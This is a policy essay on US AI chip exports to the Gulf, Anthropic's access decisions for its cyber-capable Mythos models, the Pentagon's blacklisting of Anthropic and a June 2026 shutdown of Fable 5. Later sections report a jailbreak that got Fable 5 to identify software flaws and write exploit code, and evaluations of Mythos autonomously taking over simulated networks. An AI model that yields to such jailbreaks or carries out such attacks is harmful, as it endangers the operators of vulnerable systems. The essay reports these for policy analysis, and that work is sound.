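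In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join the board, and G42 would move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which is a contract between the companies, not between governments. The US and UAE governments advised on it, and Microsoft consulted members of both parties in Congress. It covers cybersecurity, the physical security of sites, technology transfer, data protection and checks on who the customers are. Microsoft calls the agreement binding, but its public descriptions don't specify who may inspect the data centres, what happens after a breach, or whether either government could enforce the terms.

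Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the partnership a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei. The US government had influence well before anyone applied for a licence, because G42 wanted Nvidia's chips and only the Commerce Department could let it have them.

Licences then determined how fast Microsoft could expand. Under the Biden administration, it accumulated chips in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, supplied as far more powerful GB300 chips. Microsoft, which had applied for the licences, published these figures itself that November when it described the $15.2 billion it expects to spend in the UAE between 2023 and 2029. It had not yet shipped the second batch, which it intended for its own data centres, according to Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces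 $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*. Microsoft called the licence conditions strict but did not specify them.

### The diffusion rule and what replaced it

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to replace this case-by-case bargaining with a single global system. Its AI diffusion rule, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), required a licence to export certain advanced chips to any country. Eighteen close allies were largely exempt, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect refusal. Most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, would each have been allowed roughly 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027.

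American cloud companies could build beyond the allowance if they obtained a special status, which required them to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the group of allies. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 executive order.

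The rule was complicated, and many friendly governments resented the second-class status it gave them. But it set public limits in advance on how much American computing power could go abroad. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The rule remained in the regulations after that announcement. As late as July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) acknowledged that the regulations still specified a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was enforcing it only for certain groups of countries and for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a group of countries that includes China.

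The gap between the regulations' text and their enforcement led to conflicting accounts of whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed a licence for advanced chips. They had needed one since November 2023, wherever they were located. For the most powerful chips, the diffusion rule moved that requirement into the part of the regulations that BIS later said it would not enforce. On May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the older requirement still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the administration had left a loophole open for a year and that it was unclear how many chips had gone through. The BIS guidance gives NTD's account some support, because it lets data centres keep using the chips they already have until further notice.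 This permission would have had little purpose if every exporter had been applying for licences all along.

Policy on direct sales to China moved the other way. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip from the generation before its best, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. BIS then revised its licensing policy to consider such applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, in a rule that Oracle Ayano's paper *BIS's HQ Test Will Bite* (2026) dates to January 13, 2026. Supporters say that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers and earn money for American research. Opponents reply that compute is what Chinese developers lack most, and that the sales supply it. The government's share of the proceeds makes its judgement harder to trust, since the Treasury now earns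 more when BIS approves sales.

### Stargate UAE

On May 15, 2025, two days after dropping the diffusion rule, the administration joined the UAE in unveiling a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States and placed it under a new agreement between the two governments. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion project that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

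In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in US data centres for Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure venture with Oracle and SoftBank, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The UAE could reportedly import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Under the diffusion rule, the whole country could have imported only a tenth of that number over three years without special status.

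Chips arrived much more slowly than expected from the headline numbers. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 GB300s to G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, in November 2025. In a statement carried by AI Spectrum India's *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports*, G42 said that its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern their use and that it had US approval. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said the first batch under the 2025 agreement reached the country in May 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

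Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that by December 2026 G42's data-centre company had finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts and was preparing them for operation. This is 4 percent of the planned capacity of the campus, which had been unveiled 19 months earlier.

The four gigawatts of data centres due to follow Stargate UAE may not be built where the companies planned. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that showed its location on a map. The location had not been public, but two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had been attacked by Iran during the war. Other sources said that work on Stargate UAE would continue there, with some changes to protect it from air attack. They said officials now expected to spread the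 later phases across the country, with air defences, some underground halls and perhaps facilities inside mountains for military data. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details.

### July 2026: named companies no longer need a licence

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE into one of its most favoured groups of countries. BIS kept the general licence requirement for AI chips but exempted a list of recipients: Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces; G42 and its subsidiary Core42; and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI). Anthropic is not on the list. BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm.

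BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives the government's two main reasons for the change: the UAE's military partnership with the United States, including its help in the Iran war, and its commitment to keeping American technology from being misused. Only the second concerns whether the chips will be safe there. According to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026), the UAE is the only member of its new group outside the international export-control regimes, through which governments coordinate restrictions on sensitive goods.

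BIS did not ask for public comment beforehand, because the law exempts export-control rules from that step. It estimated that the change would save exporters about 50 licence applications a year, or $950 worth of paperwork. Officials had disagreed over licences for companies such as G42, partly because G42 might serve Chinese customers, and a former Commerce official told Freifeld that the rule left no room for that debate. The commerce secretary decides on additions to the list within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The rule gives the Defense and Energy departments no part in that decision.

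Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. MGX had also used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. None of this proves that money influenced the rule, which had real military reasons behind it. But a decision that benefits a business partner of the president's family should get a more open review than this one did.

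### Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in May 2025. Within 16 months, Humain had partnerships with Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Microsoft, Cisco, Qualcomm and xAI and was preparing to sell shares, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). In November 2025, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain for xAI. Later on the day of Musk's announcement, the US Commerce Department issued an authorisation for 35,000 chips, at most about 6 percent of the number Humain planned to buy.

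Humain's firmer plans are smaller. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a programme of around 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, due to start by the end of the year, with large deployments from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that an American customer will take 50 of those megawatts. Humain did not name the customer, so the public does not know which company plans to run this computing in Saudi Arabia or what for.

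The programme averages about 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 600,000 chips would need nearly 1.9 gigawatts. In November Humain signed loans of up to $667 million with a Saudi state fund. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) divides this into $293 million for chips using about 25 megawatts and $373 million for power connections that could eventually serve one gigawatt. Saudi Arabia is preparing for far more chips than Washington has approved. BIS has given it no exemption like the UAE's, so Humain still needs licences.

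### What a chip licence leaves out

Export controls apply to things that cross a border, so they don't cover much of a foreign partnership. American law did not require Microsoft to get a licence for its stake in G42. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The July rule reduces some of the compulsory filings for the UAE, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026). American screening of outgoing investment, which began in January 2025, chiefly targets China. Microsoft consulted the government about G42 anyway, but a company with less need of the government's goodwill might not have.

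The system only partly covers the choice of site. When officials review a single shipment, they can ask which building the chips are going to and refuse if it is badly protected. The July exemption, however, applies to companies, and the official list gives no addresses for G42 or Core42. If the UAE spreads its campus across several emirates, the rule does not require a new American decision about the sites.

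A company can promise future capacity without a licence, as with Humain's 600,000 chips. The announcement still makes it harder for the government to refuse a licence later. Once lenders have paid for power lines and the host state has planned its economy around the project, a refusal looks like a broken promise between allies. The Commerce Department can still refuse, but the diplomatic damage from refusing grows as more of the project is built.

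Companies can also make promises to foreign governments that the American public never sees. In December 2026 Congress released testimony showing that Nvidia had accepted "non public" conditions from Chinese regulators to win approval for buying an Israeli company. The public learned of the conditions only because Congress asked. The conditions stopped Nvidia from moving the Israeli company's technology to the United States, according to Arab News' *Nvidia agreed to 'non public' conditions with China to get key technology* (2026).

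### Testing the two arguments against the published conditions

Supporters of the Gulf partnerships say that countries with money and energy will build AI data centres whatever Washington does, so it is better for them to use American equipment under American conditions. G42's break with Huawei is the best evidence for this. The deals also bring in money, since the UAE has promised to match its own data centres with investment in American ones.

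The published rule does little to secure either benefit. It doesn't require G42 to avoid Chinese suppliers to keep its exemption, and it sets no amount or deadline for the matching investment. But G42 and Core42 lose their exemption on April 6, 2027, unless BIS extends it or they become "U.S. companies", a phrase the rule doesn't explain. The deadline gives Washington bargaining power over G42, but the exemption for Emirati government agencies has no end date.

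The rule is stricter about diversion. Every end user of an exempt shipment must be on the list, and the older bans on military and weapons-related uses by hostile states remain. A resale to a Chinese buyer would clearly break these terms. Renting out computing time is harder to police, because American export law has generally not treated it as an export of the chip. The customer checks in Microsoft's agreement with G42 and in G42's own compliance system are meant to address such rentals. Both may work well, but the descriptions come from the companies that have to comply.

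Opponents argue that the United States is placing strategic assets under foreign influence. G42's ownership supports their argument, because the man who controls the company also advises the UAE's president on national security. For purchases by the Emirati government, the rule has also removed the licence requirement that would let Washington judge each one. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* identifies a further effect that BIS had not advertised. As written, the amended tables allow Emirati government bodies to receive certain cybersecurity products without a licence, a category that includes tools for breaking into computers.

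The risk depends on how much the companies build. Losing 200 megawatts would set back OpenAI and its partners, but depending on five gigawatts would give the host country far more influence. Licence conditions also can't protect data centres from missiles, so the attack on Amazon's sites supports the opponents' worry about location, even though the UAE was a victim of it.

Some members of Congress want to take part in these decisions. After a leadership crisis at Nvidia in November 2026, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged Congress to pass several chip-control bills, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wanted such controls in the annual defence bill. One of the proposals, the Chip Security Act, would require ways to verify the location of exported chips. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the existing Gulf deals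 would survive the turmoil because they rest on agreements between governments.

### Anthropic's rule on Chinese owners

Companies as well as governments decide which foreigners may use American AI. In September 2025, Anthropic banned companies with majority Chinese owners from using its models, whether the stakes were held directly or through other firms. Until then, a Chinese group could get access through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic argued that such groups may have to share data with their governments or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models for military work or to train competing ones. The concern about competing models is also commercial, though Anthropic lost paying customers because of the rule.

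For chips, BIS looks at where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, while Anthropic adds up ownership stakes. A Singaporean start-up with no parent company, in which several Chinese firms together hold 60 percent, would fail Anthropic's test but might pass BIS's. Anthropic adopted its rule while exporters were still unsure whether Chinese subsidiaries abroad could buy advanced chips, and nine months before the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's own models.

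Anthropic published its rule, so customers could see whether it applied to them, whereas the conditions on most chip licences are not public. But a business that thinks Anthropic has misjudged it can appeal only to Anthropic, and the company can change the rule at any time. If Singapore's government objected to the treatment of firms on its territory, American diplomats could truthfully answer that their government had not made the decision.

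## April and May 2026: who may use Anthropic's Mythos, and who gets its computing time

On April 7, 2026, seven months after deciding which foreign owners to exclude from its models, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model generally. (Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the government restricted that June, are later models.) Although Anthropic had not built it as a hacking tool, Mythos Preview was good at attacking software. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), attributes this to the model's skill at programming and at working through long tasks by itself.

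Anthropic thought it would need much better safeguards before the public could use such a model safely. In the meantime, it gave chosen organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable model.

### How dangerous the model was

In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to gain complete control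 of a machine from an ordinary user's account.

The software's makers had already fixed these examples. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed since April, but this can't show that the flaw is as serious as Anthropic thinks.

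The best outside evidence came from Britain, in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute first used capture-the-flag tasks, in which a tester hides a piece of text in a vulnerable system and the model has to break in to retrieve it. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write.)

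Each of these tasks tests one skill, whereas a real attack combines many. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker must complete 32 steps to go from first exploring the network to fully controlling it. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, and no earlier model had finished.

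Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic's list price for Mythos Preview was $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, so an attempt would cost at most $12,500. At a success rate of three in ten, a full takeover would cost an attacker less than $42,000 on average.

A real company would be harder to attack than this network, because the network had no defenders or security software and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had been given access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

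In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, luck could explain some of the rise from three to six. But the new version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes Cooling Tower as an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before.

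Not everyone in government trusted Anthropic's warnings. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, one official accused the company of "fear tactics" and said it was using the model to win friends in government. Anthropic did benefit from the attention, but the British institute, which had nothing to sell, produced results that support the main claim.

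Later checks also supported it, with some corrections. By May 22, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and had rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Human reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6 percent were real flaws, but only 62.4 percent were as serious as the model had estimated, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026).

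By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A company that scans its own code can assign staff to fix the flaws it finds, but giving more people access to Mythos may not get flaws in volunteer projects fixed any sooner.

### Whom Anthropic admitted

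Anthropic named 11 outside partners. Nine are technology companies: Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the network and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them, so the public could identify only about one in five of the organisations using a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

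It makes sense to start with the largest suppliers, because when Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw, every customer who installs the update benefits. Some of the unnamed organisations may have wanted secrecy, since hackers might target anyone known to have the model. But all 11 named partners are American, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Broadcom, had recently made deals to supply Anthropic with computing capacity. Those three are also obvious candidates on technical grounds, but without published criteria, outsiders could not tell how much the business relationships mattered.

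When Anthropic enlarged the programme in June, it acknowledged that the first group had included too few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also gave a clearer idea of the partners it wanted, estimating that for most of the new ones, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A regional hospital system would struggle to meet that measure, though it might benefit if its software maker did.

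Access within government was also uneven. The NSA was one of the unnamed users, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, and British intelligence had access through UK AISI. Many American civilian agencies were still asking for access. The Energy Department could have used the model to look for weaknesses in the electricity grid, and the Treasury could have done the same for banks. The White House budget office told agencies it was looking into whether they could use the model.

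At least one group, the members of a private online forum, gained access to Mythos without permission on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. It is unclear how they did it. This was a bad sign for a programme that depended on restricting access, because every organisation that joins brings employees and contractors whose accounts someone could steal or misuse.

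### The White House objects to 70 more

In late April, Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, bringing the total to roughly 120 organisations. The White House told Anthropic that it opposed the plan. The Wall Street Journal reported this first, followed by Bloomberg, which quoted an unnamed official.

Officials gave two reasons. The first was that a larger group would create more opportunities for misuse, a concern the forum incident made plausible. But keeping companies out also created a security risk. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards, so each month of delay left defenders less time to prepare. The names of the 70 companies would help show which risk was greater, but neither side published them.

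The second reason was computing power. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less of it than its competitors and that its new supply deals would take time to produce results. They feared that extra users would limit the government's own access, according to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*) that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing the new partners with the government.

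### How a developer rations computing time

To serve a model, a developer loads its weights onto groups of chips. Each group works on many requests at once, but every extra request takes up memory and slows the others a little. Once the memory is full, new requests have to wait.

Installing more chips takes months, so developers ration the ones they have. They can limit how many tokens a customer uses per minute, reserve some chips for particular customers, process some requests before others, or raise the price. Searching code for flaws needs far more rationing than chatting because it uses far more tokens. A chatbot's answer of several hundred words uses about 1,000 tokens, so the 100 million tokens that UK AISI allowed for one simulated attack would cover about 100,000 such answers.

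A small example shows how new users could slow down existing ones. All its numbers are invented. Suppose the chips can finish 100 jobs an hour and each organisation sends 0.8 jobs an hour on average. Jobs arrive at random, vary in length and run one at a time. Standard queueing theory then gives the average time from sending a job to getting the result:

time in minutes = 60 / (jobs the chips can finish per hour − jobs arriving per hour)

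With 50 organisations, 40 jobs arrive each hour and the average time is one minute. With 120 organisations, 96 jobs arrive each hour. The chips can still finish them all, but the average time rises to 15 minutes because they have almost no spare capacity to clear a queue once it forms. The table also shows two possible remedies, assuming that 10 of the jobs each hour come from government.

| Invented case | Jobs arriving per hour | Jobs the chips can finish per hour | Average time for government | Average time for others |
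|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 organisations | 40 | 100 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 120 organisations | 96 | 100 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 120, with government jobs first | 96 | 100 | 40 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 120, with 60 percent more chips | 96 | 160 | 56 seconds | 56 seconds |

A real service runs many jobs at once, so delays would start at a higher load, but they would still rise steeply as the chips neared their limit. Both sides could therefore have been telling the truth. Anthropic might have had enough chips to serve 120 organisations, and the government's work might still have become much slower.

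The example also suggests that there was another way to protect the government besides refusing new users. Running its jobs first would have kept them fast and slowed everyone else's only slightly. This works less well if the government is a very heavy user, because the others then have little computing time left to share.

A few figures would settle the dispute:

- how much capacity Anthropic had set aside for Mythos, and how much more it expected and when;
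- how much the existing users, including the government, were using at the busiest times;
- how much the 70 new companies were likely to use;
- whether any government user had reserved capacity or priority, and how long its jobs were taking.

None of these figures are public. Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in usage credits is a hint of the scale, since that would buy between 0.8 trillion and 4 trillion tokens at list prices. But Anthropic set no period for spending the credits, so they don't show how busy the chips would be. Partners could also use the model through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the model ran partly on those companies' chips, comparing Anthropic's total computing power with its competitors' would not answer the question either.

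On June 2, Anthropic announced that it was admitting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, more than twice the number the White House had opposed five weeks earlier. It said it had worked with the US government on the expansion and that each organisation would first have to meet its security requirements. Neither side has explained what changed. New chips may have arrived, the government may have got a guarantee about its own access, or officials may have decided that delay was the greater risk.

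### The Pentagon's quarrel with the same company

White House officials worried about losing access to Mythos. At the same time, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was in court defending its decision to stop buying from Anthropic.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. At a meeting on February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and threatened otherwise to declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to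 compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The government normally reserves this label for foreign adversaries.

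The Pentagon argues that a military can't depend on a supplier that may object in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a restriction. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record link this complaint to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a critical supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

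Anthropic replies that Claude is not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also presented evidence that it can't see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it.

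The NSA's reported use of Mythos was awkward because the agency is part of the Defense Department, and the Pentagon's order told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems and networks within 180 days. The order did not distinguish between uses, though there is a sensible reason to trust the model for some and not others. The NSA could discard a bad answer when it used the model to check its own systems for flaws, whereas a weapons system that relied on Claude might fail if the model refused an instruction. The Pentagon and Anthropic declined to comment to Axios, so the public does not know how the NSA justified using the model.

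### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond.

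The law in this case covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. During the case, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation and said instead that the danger was a sabotaged update. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. She also cited an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

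The federal appeals court in Washington handled the challenge under the second law, passed in 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. On September 25 it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause important operations to fail.

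The ruling depended in large part on the wording of the law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's detailed summary of the opinion, explains that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product. The majority said this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic had bad intentions. Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not help its case, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions.

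The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive, since the law lists it alongside acts such as sabotage. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. Her warning is serious because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the majority's reading would let a secretary treat an openly stated restriction as a security threat. The Pentagon's worry about unpredictable models also has some merit, but it applies to every supplier. In California, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models of its kind.

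Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to choose a different supplier. They disagreed about whether it could also officially find Anthropic to be a danger, which discourages other customers. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

The designation under the 2018 law stands for now, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling prevents the government from enforcing the other designation, Trump's ban across federal agencies, or Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear its case, arguing that the September decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit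 Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who knew, who could object and who answered

Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies about Mythos before it gave anyone else the model, and some partners had used it for weeks by April 7. Before any general release, the public learned that the model existed, but not who most of its users were.

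The officials could object to Anthropic's choices, but no American law required the company to listen, and no one had the power to correct the list or penalise the company if it chose badly in April. A water company that Anthropic had left out could ask to join but had nowhere to appeal. Anthropic did explain itself afterwards, publishing a first public report after 45 days when it had promised one within 90. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects. In October it opened a programme with three levels of access, for which outside security teams can apply.

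The White House's objection was even harder to examine. It came before Executive Order 14409 and rested on no published rule. The White House released no written decision, so the public depended on anonymous officials for the reasons. Those officials spoke for a government that was supposed to protect everyone who relies on vulnerable software, but was also a customer that wanted its own jobs to run quickly. A hospital company waiting for Mythos could not tell which of these interests had kept it out.

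Anthropic could argue with the White House in private, but it was in a weak position to refuse. It was fighting the Pentagon in court, and the White House was drafting an order that would let other agencies use Anthropic's models despite the designation. It is not known whether this affected Anthropic's response. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that regulating through contracts gives the agency that negotiates them enormous power. An informal objection from a government that is also a customer can have a similar effect, and outsiders then have no contract to read.

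The companies waiting for Mythos had no signed decision to challenge in court. The supply-chain designation was much harsher, but Hegseth had signed it and the law required him to give written reasons. Lin could compare those reasons with the evidence and strike down what she found unlawful.

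## June 2026: a jailbreak report takes Fable 5 offline

A week after expanding Project Glasswing, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 went on sale to the public on June 9, 2026, with the strictest safeguards the company had used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of Glasswing partners for defensive work. On June 12, Anthropic shut off both versions for every customer because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using them.

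### From release to return

*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected. On the evening of June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers. The researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws when its safeguards should have stopped it. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies, which Axios did not name, called officials that evening or the next morning.

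An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a call at 1 p.m. in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic didn't comply. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the deadline, and took effect immediately.

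The letter covered foreign nationals both in the United States and abroad, including some Anthropic staff. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off everyone's access to the models by about 10 p.m.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

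The restriction did not match the danger well, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have complied with the letter and kept selling Fable 5 to every American without fixing it. The letter also covered Mythos 5, although Amazon's report was about Fable 5's safeguards and Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5 to chosen partners. Commerce used its power over exports to get a recall, which no federal AI law provided for.

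### Two accounts of the refusal

David Sacks gave the administration's version on X the next day. He had been the White House's AI czar and, according to Tom's Hardware, now co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Dario Amodei had refused when the administration asked him to fix the problem or withdraw the model. New Kerala (2026), an Indian news site, quotes Sacks calling this a "reasonable safety request" and saying the government had acted "reluctantly".

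Sacks's best argument was that Anthropic could hardly dismiss the jailbreak after presenting Mythos as dangerous. In April, Anthropic had said that the public could not safely have such a model without much better safeguards, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depended on those safeguards working. Officials who heard of a way around them on Thursday night could not have known its extent by Friday. They could reverse a shutdown within weeks, unlike the harm to patients from an attack on a hospital.

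Other officials told Politico that the export controls were a last resort and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. Nolan (2026) summarises these reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

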